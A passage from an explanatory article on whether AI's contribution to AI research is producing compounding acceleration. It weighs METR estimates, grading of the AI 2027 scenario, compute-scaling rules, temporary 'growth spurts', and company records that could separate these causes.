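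Even a real jump wouldn't show that the speed-up compounds, because a one-time doubling of the pace would produce the same jump. Each further gain of 14 points would take less time than the last only if the speed-up compounded. Detecting this pattern would require at least two more such gains, and probably more, because individual models fall several points above or below the trend.

*AI 2027* offers another comparison because it laid out a compounding path in advance. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Their July estimate was about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%. The rise is consistent with acceleration, but the later estimates also used more data and somewhat different methods.

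### Other causes of faster progress

Companies could also be improving their models faster because they have more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause at Anthropic, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that computing power for experiments is a likely driver. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but became less comfortable with doing so.

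Greenblatt's rule of thumb gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Under this rule, the pace of research scales with computing power raised to the power 0.45, so a company would need about 4.7 times its expected computing power to double its pace through added computing power alone. Less than half of that increase could produce half the expected growth in pace. Doubling the computing power for experiments would raise the pace by 37%.

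Cunningham and colleagues define acceleration as self-sustaining only if it would continue without any growth in staff or computing power. If a company buys more chips each year, its research could speed up for a while even if its AI contributed nothing. Chip purchases and AI's contributions to research can also reinforce each other. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and this wider loop could sustain acceleration even if the software loop alone is too weak.

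AI could also speed up research only briefly. Suppose the cost of training a model is split equally between two processes, and AI makes one of them almost free. Efficiency nearly doubles and then stops improving, because the other process now accounts for nearly all the cost. Some kinds of improvement also have low limits. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary speed-up like this a growth spurt, and they expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster. Several spurts in a row could look like a compounding loop until the easy improvements run out.

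Company records could help separate these causes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking how companies divide their computing power, how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of people. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the share of technical advances that AI produced. If efficiency grew faster while research staff and computing power stayed on their old trends, and AI supplied a rising share of the advances, the software loop would be the most likely explanation. OpenAI's figures show why such records matter. In the six months to July 2026, AI took on far more of the work, but the share of the company's research computing that went to running coding agents also grew a hundredfold.

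The acceleration may remain limited to AI research. Tadepalli points out that forecasters who expect slow progress often accept that AI could soon automate AI research. They doubt that an automated researcher could quickly produce AI that beats experts in every other field, because that may require data that companies can't collect by running programs. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, too, the ability to improve algorithms can accelerate without a matching rise in broader abilities. METR's estimate for Anthropic therefore supports the AI Futures Project's dates for an automated AI researcher more than its dates for AI that outperforms experts at everything.
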